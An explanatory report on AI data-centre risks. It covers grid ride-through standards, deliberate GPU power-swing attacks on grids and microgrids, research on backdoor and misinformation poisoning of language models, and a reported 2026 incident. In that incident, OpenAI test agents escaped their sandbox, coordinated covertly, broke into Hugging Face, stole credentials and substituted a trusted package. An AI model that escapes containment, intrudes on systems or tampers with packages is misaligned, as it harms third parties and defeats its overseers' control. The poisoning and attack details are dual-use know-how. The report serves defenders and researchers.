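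On 16 July, six days before the second event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of 2026. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* points out that the order could lead to data centres being held directly accountable for the first time.

By mid-October the proposed standards had passed NERC's final ballot. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that they would cover computing loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC's draft criteria in May had started at 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts, so many smaller sites would apparently no longer be covered. In November NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*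 (Patel, 2026).

NERC's first set of standards will not include minimum requirements for riding through grid disturbances, which PJM does not expect until 2027. PJM has therefore asked FERC to approve its own requirements, which would take effect on 16 January 2027. New sites of 50 megawatts or more would have to comply before they connect, and existing ones would generally have a year to do so.

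Texas moved faster, and its ride-through rules took effect on 1 August 2026. The Texas grid operator had proposed them for sites with a peak demand of 75 megawatts or more where electronic equipment, such as servers, accounts for at least half of the demand, according to slides from NERC (2026).

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, argues that data centres disconnect too early in response to faults that the grid has cleared correctly, rather than staying connected. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, wants rules that respect the limits of the equipment and do not single out one industry. Savalia accepts that staying connected has drawbacks. A disturbance would reach further into the building, some changes would take years, and some of the equipment now in use can't stay connected through a fault at all.

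The case for binding rules is still stronger. An operator that loosens its settings puts its own servers at risk for the benefit of everyone on the grid, so few operators will volunteer. Wind and solar plants had the same problem earlier, when their electronics disconnected during minor disturbances. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019, but Savalia notes that the plants ended up under mandatory standards.

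### Why AI training makes the power draw swing

A data centre can also disturb the grid while it stays connected. The GPUs in a training run work in lockstep, so their power draw rises while they compute and falls while they wait for one another's results. This cycle repeats throughout the run.

Most published measurements of power draw cover single chips or servers. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) reproduces one for an older NVIDIA chip, the V100. The chip's draw reached nearly 170 watts during heavy computing and changed by almost one kilowatt a second. The paper also cites measurements of a server with eight newer H100 chips. The server's draw fluctuated sharply between the phases of training.

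Ji and colleagues extrapolate from the V100 figure to a rise of more than 1,000 megawatts a second for a whole data centre. That seems too high. They say a large site has over 100,000 GPUs, and 100,000 GPUs each rising by one kilowatt a second would add 100 megawatts a second. The rise would also last only about a sixth of a second, until each chip reached full power, and would add 17 megawatts in total. Newer chips draw several times as much power, and the largest sites have more of them, so real swings can be far bigger.

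NERC has reported large oscillations that develop within seconds, too fast for operators to respond by hand. Regular fluctuations in load are more troublesome than irregular ones of the same size. Generators in different parts of a grid naturally oscillate slightly against each other, and a load that rises and falls in step with them can amplify that motion, as small, timed pushes do on a playground swing.

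Ji and colleagues cite a joint proposal by Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA that describes three ways to reduce swings in power draw. Software can give waiting GPUs extra work so that their power does not drop, although this wastes electricity. The chips can limit how quickly their power changes. Batteries or capacitors in the rack can supply the peaks and recharge in the troughs.

Suppose a site's power draw alternates every second between 400 and 200 megawatts. To hold the grid's supply steady at 300, storage must deliver 100 megawatts for one second and absorb 100 the next. Each delivery takes only 28 kilowatt-hours, about half of what an electric car's battery holds, but it is hard to deliver 100 megawatts and repeat the cycle 43,200 times a day. Capacitors suit this better than batteries, which wear out with repeated charging.

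Handling a training run that stops altogether takes far more storage than smoothing its power swings. Some grid operators limit how quickly a customer's demand may change. Song and colleagues give the limits as 10 megawatts a minute in Alberta and up to 60 in Denmark. If the run in the example crashed and the servers' demand fell from 300 megawatts to almost nothing, the site would have to reduce its draw from the grid over five minutes under the Danish limit or half an hour under the Albertan one. Batteries would have to absorb the excess, which would be 12.5 megawatt-hours in Denmark and 75 in Alberta. Even 12.5 megawatt-hours is 450 times the energy needed to smooth one swing. The data centre's operator could reduce the storage needed by running filler work on the idle GPUs and winding it down slowly.

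PJM's proposal does not yet include such limits, but PJM plans to develop them.

### Bit2Watt: swings that a tenant causes on purpose

Ji and colleagues asked whether a cloud customer could deliberately create harmful swings in power draw. Their attacker is an ordinary tenant who rents a large number of GPUs, without breaking into anything or having special privileges. The tenant only controls when the rented chips run hard and when they sit idle. They can do this with a program written for the purpose, or by modifying a normal-looking training run, which would be harder to recognise.

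The attack targets a local grid that gets most of its power from solar panels and batteries. These sources feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices that turn direct current into alternating current. A spinning generator resists sudden changes because of its mass, whereas an inverter measures the grid's voltage and corrects its output many times a second. Fast swings in demand can upset those corrections, so that the inverter adds to the disturbance instead of damping it.

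The researchers ran experiments on real GPUs and on real solar inverters connected to the grid, and used calculations and simulations for the effects on larger systems. Their main result is for a one-megawatt local system that gets 90 per cent of its power from sources such as solar panels, with an attacker who controls 1,000 GPUs. They report two numbers:

- **Harmonic distortion of 46.8 per cent.** Alternating current should follow a smooth wave. Distortion measures the unwanted faster waves on top of it, as a share of the main one.
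- **A damping ratio of −0.27.** With a positive ratio, an oscillation dies away after a disturbance. With a negative one it grows. At −0.27 it would grow almost sixfold with each cycle, until a limit in the equipment stopped it or a protective device switched something off.

Distortion of 46.8 per cent raises the total current by a factor of √(1 + 0.468²), or about 1.10, because the main wave and the unwanted waves combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Heating in the cables is proportional to the square of the current, so it rises by about 22 per cent. The extra heat is enough to strain transformers and cables, but it is much less than half the power, so Ji and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that nearly half the current does no useful work and turns into heat. They also report that distortion was only about 20 per cent higher than without an attack, so their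 test system was already heavily distorted.

In the most extreme simulations, protective devices cut off the data centre's load and the disturbance spread until it blacked out more than 80 per cent of a large power system.

Some of the assumptions are realistic. Cloud companies rent out thousands of GPUs, customers control their own training code, and much of the monitoring equipment in data centres takes readings too slowly to detect very fast swings in power.

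Other assumptions strongly favour the attacker. A thousand modern GPUs can draw most of a megawatt or more, so in the main test one tenant controls much or all of the load on the local grid. At a site that draws 1,000 megawatts, the same share would take roughly a million chips. The paper also assumes, as a worst case, that all the GPUs change their power draw in perfect step. In practice, small differences in timing would smooth out the fastest swings, and the capacitors and UPS systems between the chips and the grid would probably absorb much of what remained. Few large data centres depend on inverters for 90 per cent of their power. A tenant renting at this scale would be a known customer with a contract and a payment record.

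The local findings are therefore plausible for a small site with its own solar supply and little storage. The evidence that a large system could black out is much weaker, because this has been shown only in simulation and requires every unfavourable assumption to hold at once.

Ji and colleagues call for defences that address the scheduling of computing jobs and the design of power electronics together. A cloud provider might, for example, limit how fast any one tenant's power draw can change, or spread a tenant's chips over several power feeds. The storage and smoothing that operators already install to handle power swings from normal training would also help, because they can absorb many deliberate swings too.

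### An attack on the load and the solar inverters together

*AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (Yu, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) studies a data centre on a microgrid, a small grid with its own power sources. The assumed attacker has more access than the tenant in Bit2Watt. The attacker can send requests to the AI service like any user, worded to take an unusual amount of computing. The attacker has also broken into the system that updates the solar inverters' settings, and can read voltage and current measurements from the microgrid. The attacker has no physical access and keeps the altered settings within their permitted range, so no protective device reacts at once.

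Song and colleagues describe why a heavier computing load can make a small grid less stable. Servers draw a nearly constant amount of power whatever the voltage. If the voltage falls by 10 per cent, the current rises by about 11 per cent, which tends to pull the voltage down further. The more such load there is, the more the inverters have to correct, and the altered settings make them worse at correcting.

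Yu and colleagues used a mathematical model of the microgrid and fitted the data centre's electrical behaviour to data from a real one. They allowed for errors in the sunshine forecast and for uncertainty about how much the hostile requests would raise demand. In their case studies, lasting oscillations occurred only when both parts of the attack were combined, and only at certain times. The inverters' frequency then strayed more than 20 per cent from normal. At the other times they tested, the disturbance stayed within bounds.

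A 20 per cent frequency deviation on a 60-hertz system is 12 hertz, more than 250 times the deviation in Virginia in 2024. Real equipment would disconnect long before the deviation got that large, so in practice the microgrid would shut down. The data centre would then depend on its UPS and generators, or on the main grid if it has a connection.

The hostile requests are the more plausible half of the attack. Yu and colleagues cite research in which such requests made a language model take more than 250 times as long to respond. But a slower reply does not necessarily mean a higher power draw. Servers that are already busy can't draw much more power, and a provider can limit how much work it accepts from each user.

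Access to the inverters is a much bigger assumption. Such access is possible, since researchers have found weaknesses in commercial solar inverters, as they have in UPS and cooling controls. But an intruder who had it may be able to interrupt the supply more simply, such as by switching the inverters off. The combined attack would mainly appeal to someone who wanted the failure to look like an accident.

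Yu and colleagues propose assessing the danger by forecasting when a microgrid would be vulnerable. An operator could also use the forecast to decide when to keep more battery power in reserve or refuse changes to the inverters' settings. The attack needs both parts, so securing the system that updates the inverters would be enough to stop it.

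## How 250 documents poisoned language models of different sizes

A data centre can also pass on harm by training a model on poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in language models of four sizes. In each case 250 poisoned documents were enough, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

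Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. Larger models would then be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned text.

### The experiment

Souly and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

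The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish, a harmless behaviour, whenever the trigger appeared. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred tokens of random gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training, whereas a backdoor that makes a model answer dangerous questions shows up only after the developer has trained the model to refuse them.

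To measure success, the researchers gave each model 300 openings of ordinary texts, with and without the trigger, and let it continue them. They then compared the perplexity of the continuations:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability of each token given the text before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20, as if each token came from a choice among 20 equally likely ones. Sensible prose has a low perplexity and gibberish a high one.

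Souly and colleagues counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Models of different sizes acquired the backdoor at similar stages of training, after processing a similar number of poisoned documents.

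The researchers then tested a different behaviour in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples and hardly on their share.

Packing the poisoned samples closely together made the attack less efficient. Training software adjusts a model's weights after each batch of text, and Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of these adjustments, however many poisoned samples each batch contains. A poisoned Pythia scored about the same as the original on standard tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

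### Why a fixed number matters

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. The largest model trained on 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share was therefore

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent.

Earlier work usually assumed that 0.1 per cent of the training data was poisoned. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) report in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* that Zhang and colleagues planted several lasting behaviours with that share, and made a model produce gibberish with only 0.001 per cent. But Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so a fixed share of poisoned documents was also a fixed number, and their experiment cannot show which of the two matters.

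The table shows how far the two assumptions diverge as models grow. The last column assumes poisoned documents of the same average length.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1 per cent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
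| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

For the largest model, an attacker who needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the training text would have to supply about 620 times as many documents as Souly and colleagues used. For a training set of 10 trillion tokens, that share would be about 6 million documents. If 250 were still enough, they would make up about 0.000004 per cent of the text. Assuming so is an extrapolation, because Souly and colleagues did not test models trained on anywhere near that much text.

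An independent study allows a rough check on smaller models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often the models rated a sentence favouring that company as more likely than the same sentence with the names swapped. They set the amount of poison as a share of the training data, so multiplying that share by the size of the training set gives the number of poisoned tokens.

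| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

A similar amount of poison shifted the larger model about as far as the smaller one, even though its share of the larger model's training data was a tenth as large. Both models were measured before their final training, which removed most of the effect, but the results fit the claim that the amount of poison matters more than its share.

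Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the dilution. Another likely reason is that the trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so more clean text doesn't weaken its link with gibberish, as normal uses of a common word would. The fixed number may therefore not hold for false claims that clean text constantly contradicts.

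Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned ones needed. The researchers fitted the results with the equation

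success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−*k*), with *k* = 0.86^*b*,

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 50 per cent, it gives about 17 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 20 among 100,000. Other equations could fit the results equally well, so the exact numbers mean little, but the weak dependence on *n* agrees with the measurements. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80 per cent of the time, again in datasets from 1,000 to 100,000.

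### How outsiders get text into training data

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the data themselves. An outside attacker has to place text where a developer will collect it.

An attacker can publish on the public web, edit Wikipedia or, if a dataset consists of a list of web addresses, buy a lapsed address and change what it shows. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. That would amount to about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, an open training dataset. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, but developers often buy it from outside contractors, whose staff could include an attacker.

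Graf and colleagues studied another route, the comment sections of other people's websites. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers rely on, and simulated what would happen to a poisoned comment on each, without posting anything on real sites. The table lists the stages between the web page and the training set.

| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
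| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying the five shares gives 0.13 per cent, or about one page in 750. An attacker who tried pages at random would therefore need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 comments into the data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

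That number could be too high or too low. Most of the attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker would skip those pages and need only about 6,300 comments. But more would be needed if logins, spam filters or moderators blocked some of the comments, or if the archive did not copy some of the pages again while the comments were still there.

It's also unlikely that 250 comments would have the same effect as 250 documents. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain fewer than 10,000 words, whereas the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues contained 420,000 tokens.

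Ordinary filters provide some accidental protection, because rejecting a page also removes any poisoned comment on it. But the filters assess whole pages, so a poisoned comment on a good page is likely to survive. The three filters let through 7.2 per cent of pages with natural comments and 5.5 per cent of pages with poisoned ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant.

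Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference in the simulation, presumably because the pages around the comments were all different. Comparing shorter passages would catch comments copied word for word, but not ones reworded for each site.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them, which can remove some kinds of poison. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rephrasing removed gibberish and repeated instructions, so it might well have stopped the documents in the 250-document experiment. But about two thirds of false claims written in normal prose survived.

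### Does the poison survive later training?

Pretraining, the long first stage of training, uses web text. Before release, the developer then fine-tunes the model on chosen examples of good answers, and often trains it further by rewarding better answers over worse ones. Each of these later stages may weaken a backdoor.

When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model further on clean web text, the backdoor faded slowly. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had only three cases and drew no general rule. In the Llama tests, training on about 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero.

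Training against the specific misbehaviour worked much faster. GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned to switch to German, so the researchers fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 brought its success rate below 30 per cent. The same method almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. But a developer can only do this for misbehaviour it has thought of. Safety training covers dangerous requests, but probably not a sudden change of language.

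The company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted also faded after fine-tuning on clean conversations. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training data raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent. After fine-tuning, the preference was 54.0 per cent in the poisoned model and 51.3 per cent in an unpoisoned one. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent.

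In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported a much more worrying result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models from scratch and turned each into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data. In a successful attack, the trigger made the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker, which could give the attacker control of the computer.

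The table shows the results for a poisoned share of 0.1 per cent. The researchers tried each request 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent issued the command at least once, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower.

| Parameters | Trigger that can occur in normal work | Rare trigger planted by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
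| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples, and they scored about as well as unpoisoned agents on tests of ordinary work. In larger models, the attack was stronger but the company preferences faded more. This may be because clean training conversations can correct a general preference but do not affect a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them.

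These results do not show that 250 documents could take over a commercial agent. A share of 0.1 per cent equals about 500,000 of the documents that Hu and colleagues used. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4 per cent of requests, in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents in the earlier experiment. A similar amount of poisoned text had reliably produced gibberish in that experiment, but it had only a weak effect when the behaviour was more complicated and had to survive later training.

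Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same 100 billion tokens, so they could not test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the dataset grows. Their study is also not an independent replication of the 2025 experiment, since Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but their largest model had 4 billion parameters, compared with 13 billion in the 2025 experiment. Many developers also train on high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the effect of this stage on a backdoor is unknown.

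### False medical advice

A wrong answer about a vaccine may be harder to recognise than gibberish. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested poisoning that causes this kind of error in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from an American government health agency, describes the study as a simulated attack on a popular training dataset. The dataset was The Pile, which includes medical research as well as web text.

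The researchers used AI to write 150,000 medical articles containing misinformation within 24 hours. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with about 2,000 articles containing vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8 per cent, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

The dose was small, about two and a half times the number of tokens in the 250 documents. The effect was also much weaker than the gibberish backdoor's, probably because the dataset contained plenty of accurate text about vaccines. But this poison needs no trigger, so it can affect the answers given to any patient who asks about vaccines. A small effect could matter if millions of people used the model.

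The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the study's senior researcher works, reports that the most popular open medical tests failed to detect the poison. A model can score well overall and still give bad answers on one topic, especially if the test has few questions about it. TechSpot reports that neither better prompts nor fine-tuning on instructions repaired the models. That contrasts with the company preferences in the study by Graf and colleagues, so developers can't assume that later training will remove false information.

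Alber and colleagues had more success checking the answers. Their program picks out medical terms and compares the claims about them with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. It caught 91.9 per cent of harmful answers, and about four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful.

The second figure, the share of warnings that are right, would be lower in everyday use if harmful answers are rarer there than in the test. If half the answers in the test were harmful, the program must have flagged about 23 per cent of the sound ones. At the same rates, among 10,000 everyday answers of which 100 are harmful, it would catch 92 but also flag about 2,300 sound answers, so only about one warning in 26 would be right. A hospital could still use such a check to send answers to a doctor, but not to block them automatically.

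The web already contains a great deal of medical misinformation that nobody wrote to mislead an AI model. TechSpot notes that the researchers call this "incidental" poisoning. It has the same effect on a model as a deliberate attack, so filtering out false medical claims is useful even if nobody is attacking the model.

### Is poisoning a cheap way to sabotage a rival's AI?

Because 250 documents were enough to poison the models, sabotaging a rival might seem cheap. Writing the documents costs very little, the attacker needs no access to the rival's data centre, and the documents may be hard to trace. The damage might also go unnoticed for months.

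Sabotage may still be expensive even when the documents cost little to produce. The text has to get into the training data, its effect has to survive the rest of training, and the resulting behaviour has to do harm that matters to the rival. The 250-document experiment started with the text already in the data, left it largely unresolved whether the effect would survive training, and did not test whether the behaviour could do such harm.

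Targeting a single rival is difficult because developers collect much of the same public web, so poison meant for a foreign competitor could end up in models at home. The attacker also has little control over timing, since months may pass between a developer copying a web page and releasing a model trained on it. An attacker has a better chance if the rival publishes its data sources and filters, as some open projects do, or trains in a language with relatively little text online. Graf and colleagues warn that smaller language communities are particularly exposed.

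The harm depends on what the backdoor makes the model do. A backdoor that makes it produce gibberish has no effect until someone enters the trigger. Once users complain, the developer can block the trigger in incoming requests and keep running the model. The rival would suffer some embarrassment and have to pay for the repair, unless the model was doing something where a short failure is dangerous.

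An attacker who wanted to make the rival's model worse at everything would need far more poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the loss of general quality as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. In their training runs it approximately followed

loss of quality = *C* × (poisoned share)^*a*,

where *C* and *a* depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. This makes the share important again. If *a* were 1, reducing the poisoned share from 1 per cent to the 0.00016 per cent of the 250-document experiment would make the damage about 6,000 times smaller. If *a* were 0.5, the damage would still be about 80 times smaller. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than studies of backdoors do, so applying their formula to such a tiny dose is speculative, but it gives no reason to expect 250 documents to hold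 back a rival's research.

The case for sabotage is strongest with agents, because a backdoored agent that runs hostile commands could steal data or damage systems. If the trigger occurs in normal work, the attacker doesn't need to deliver it. Even a writing style can serve as a trigger. Abbas and colleagues fine-tuned two small Llama models on data that paired African American Vernacular English with toxic replies. The models then became much more toxic towards people writing in that dialect, but changed comparatively little for standard English. An attacker could use the same approach to harm one group of a rival's users while most tests looked normal.

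For such purposes, though, an attacker often has simpler options. One is indirect prompt injection, in which a model that searches the web or handles documents encounters hostile instructions in a page while it is working. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* rates this as often more pressing than data poisoning for such medical tools. The attacker can see the result at once and try again, without waiting for the next model.

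Poisoning therefore takes little effort to attempt but is unreliable as sabotage. It may suit an attacker who would accept a small chance of harming any of several developers. It would not suit a government that wants to delay a particular rival by a particular date, unless that government could add the text after the training data had been filtered or had someone inside the company. That judgement could change if researchers show that a few hundred documents can plant a harmful agent behaviour in a large model and that the behaviour survives all later training.

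### What developers can do

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they work before, during or after training. Before training, a developer can remove suspicious samples. During training, it can favour trusted samples or limit the influence of doubtful ones. After training, it can look for signs of a backdoor, screen incoming requests for triggers or train the model further on clean data.

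Because the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a filter has to leave fewer than that number in the training data. In the gibberish experiment 250 documents worked and 100 did not, so a filter that removed 60 per cent of the 250 would have stopped the attack. But an attacker who knew this could supply 625 documents and still have 250 left. A filter that removed 99 per cent would raise the number needed to 25,000, which would take more work to produce and be easier to notice. Developers can filter web text strictly because discarding some good pages does little harm when billions remain. They have less text to spare in specialised fields and smaller languages.

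Filters work best against poisoned documents that look unusual. Hu and colleagues used documents that resembled ordinary technical writing, and their more dangerous trigger contained no rare characters. A filter that searches for strange strings would miss both the documents and that trigger.

Provenance records help with poison that looks normal. They show where each piece of text came from, when the developer collected it and who could have changed it. Graf and colleagues suggest three ways to use such information:

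- Separate comments from the main text of a page, then remove them or filter them more strictly.
- Give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in.
- Compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments as riskier.

Website owners can help by requiring logins, limiting how fast one visitor can post and removing repetitive comments. They already have a reason to, since their human readers dislike spam.

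If someone discovers a backdoor after training, the developer can search its records for the source of the poisoned documents and exclude everything else from that source. Removing the backdoor from the finished model may still require more training, or a new run from a checkpoint saved before the poison entered. A developer that kept neither records nor early checkpoints may have to start again. In any case, the developer also needs to warn the makers of any models derived from the poisoned one.

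No filter will catch everything, so Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what an agent may do. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment with access only to what the task requires, allow only approved commands, and ask a person to confirm risky ones. These limits don't depend on finding the trigger or the poisoned documents, and they also protect against prompt injection. They don't protect a patient who receives false medical advice, because the answer itself is harmful.

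## The Hugging Face intrusion, and how a tampered model would spread

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the best-known model hub. An intruder who altered a popular model there could reach many organisations at once, without getting poisoned text past each developer's filters.

Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with a public model, but the agents got far enough into its systems to show that such tampering is possible.

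### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Some tasks were impossible, which ExploitGym's developers had not intended.

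The agents could install software from a package service that OpenAI hosted for them. On 8 July, agents that were stuck began using it to leave one another messages and to reach the internet through a previously unknown flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control.

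On 11 July the agents uploaded malicious datasets that caused Hugging Face's processing servers to reveal credentials and run the agents' commands.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI (2026) at first gave the same reason. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Most already had the right flag because they had worked out how the test generated it, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

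The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. The transcripts were so long that they used AI tools for much of the reading, though they describe these tools as often unreliable. Their account of the agents' motive is still better supported than Hugging Face's earlier one, because Hugging Face had to infer the motive largely from the commands the agents ran.

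Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to the same kind of activity but advised that the test could continue.

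### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one machine. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to a single server to administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of machines that run as one system. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, messaging platform and code storage, and downloaded four private code repositories.

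Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces". Spaces are applications that users run on the hub. Hugging Face also checked the software it publishes and found it clean. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later timeline in which the company said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, all apparently related to the tests.

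According to OpenAI's technical report, however, the agents did write to the public part of the hub. They used public datasets to pass commands to the captured servers and to store stolen data, including a private archive that they encrypted and uploaded in five parts. Nothing suggests that they altered models or data that other people rely on. They also changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and submitted the change as a draft, which never became part of the software that Hugging Face runs.

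The finding about public models comes from Hugging Face itself, which had help from outside forensic specialists. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour and did not inspect the hub's files. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, but these were only the ones it could recover. Tampering is also unlikely because changing a popular model would not have helped the agents with the test.

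### Harm from one company's computers to another's

OpenAI's research computers were both a carrier of harm and a target. Agents running on them attacked Hugging Face, the main outside target, and by 19 July agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The agents launched the attack on Hugging Face from a test application they had taken over, which someone was running on the cloud service Modal. Hugging Face would have become a carrier too if the agents had altered a model or dataset that other developers then downloaded.

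Inside OpenAI, an agent carried out a small supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with something that others will later install. The agent got the package service to store its own software under the name of a trusted package. Any machine that requested the trusted package could have received the agent's version instead. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that another machine had loaded the software.

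The same kind of substitution on a public hub could affect thousands of organisations. An intruder could replace the weights of a popular open model with a copy that contains a backdoor but performs as well as the original on ordinary tests.

### Downloading the model and training it further

Everyone who downloads the replacement receives the complete backdoor. A downloader can detect the change by comparing the file's checksum with one that the developer published before the intrusion, ideally somewhere other than the hub. A checksum calculated from the replacement would match it, so the comparison would not reveal the change.

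The hub can delete the file as soon as someone discovers the problem, but it can't delete the copies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tampered version stays up for ten days and 1,000 people download it each day. If one downloader in a hundred publishes a derived model, and 500 people download each of those, there are

10,000 + (100 × 500) = 60,000

tampered copies. The hub's records for the original model would cover only a sixth of them. The hub could trace the rest if every derived model's page named its parent correctly, but some developers publish elsewhere or leave the parent out.

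Many derived models come from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. The developer leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Each table of weights *W*₀ becomes

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*,

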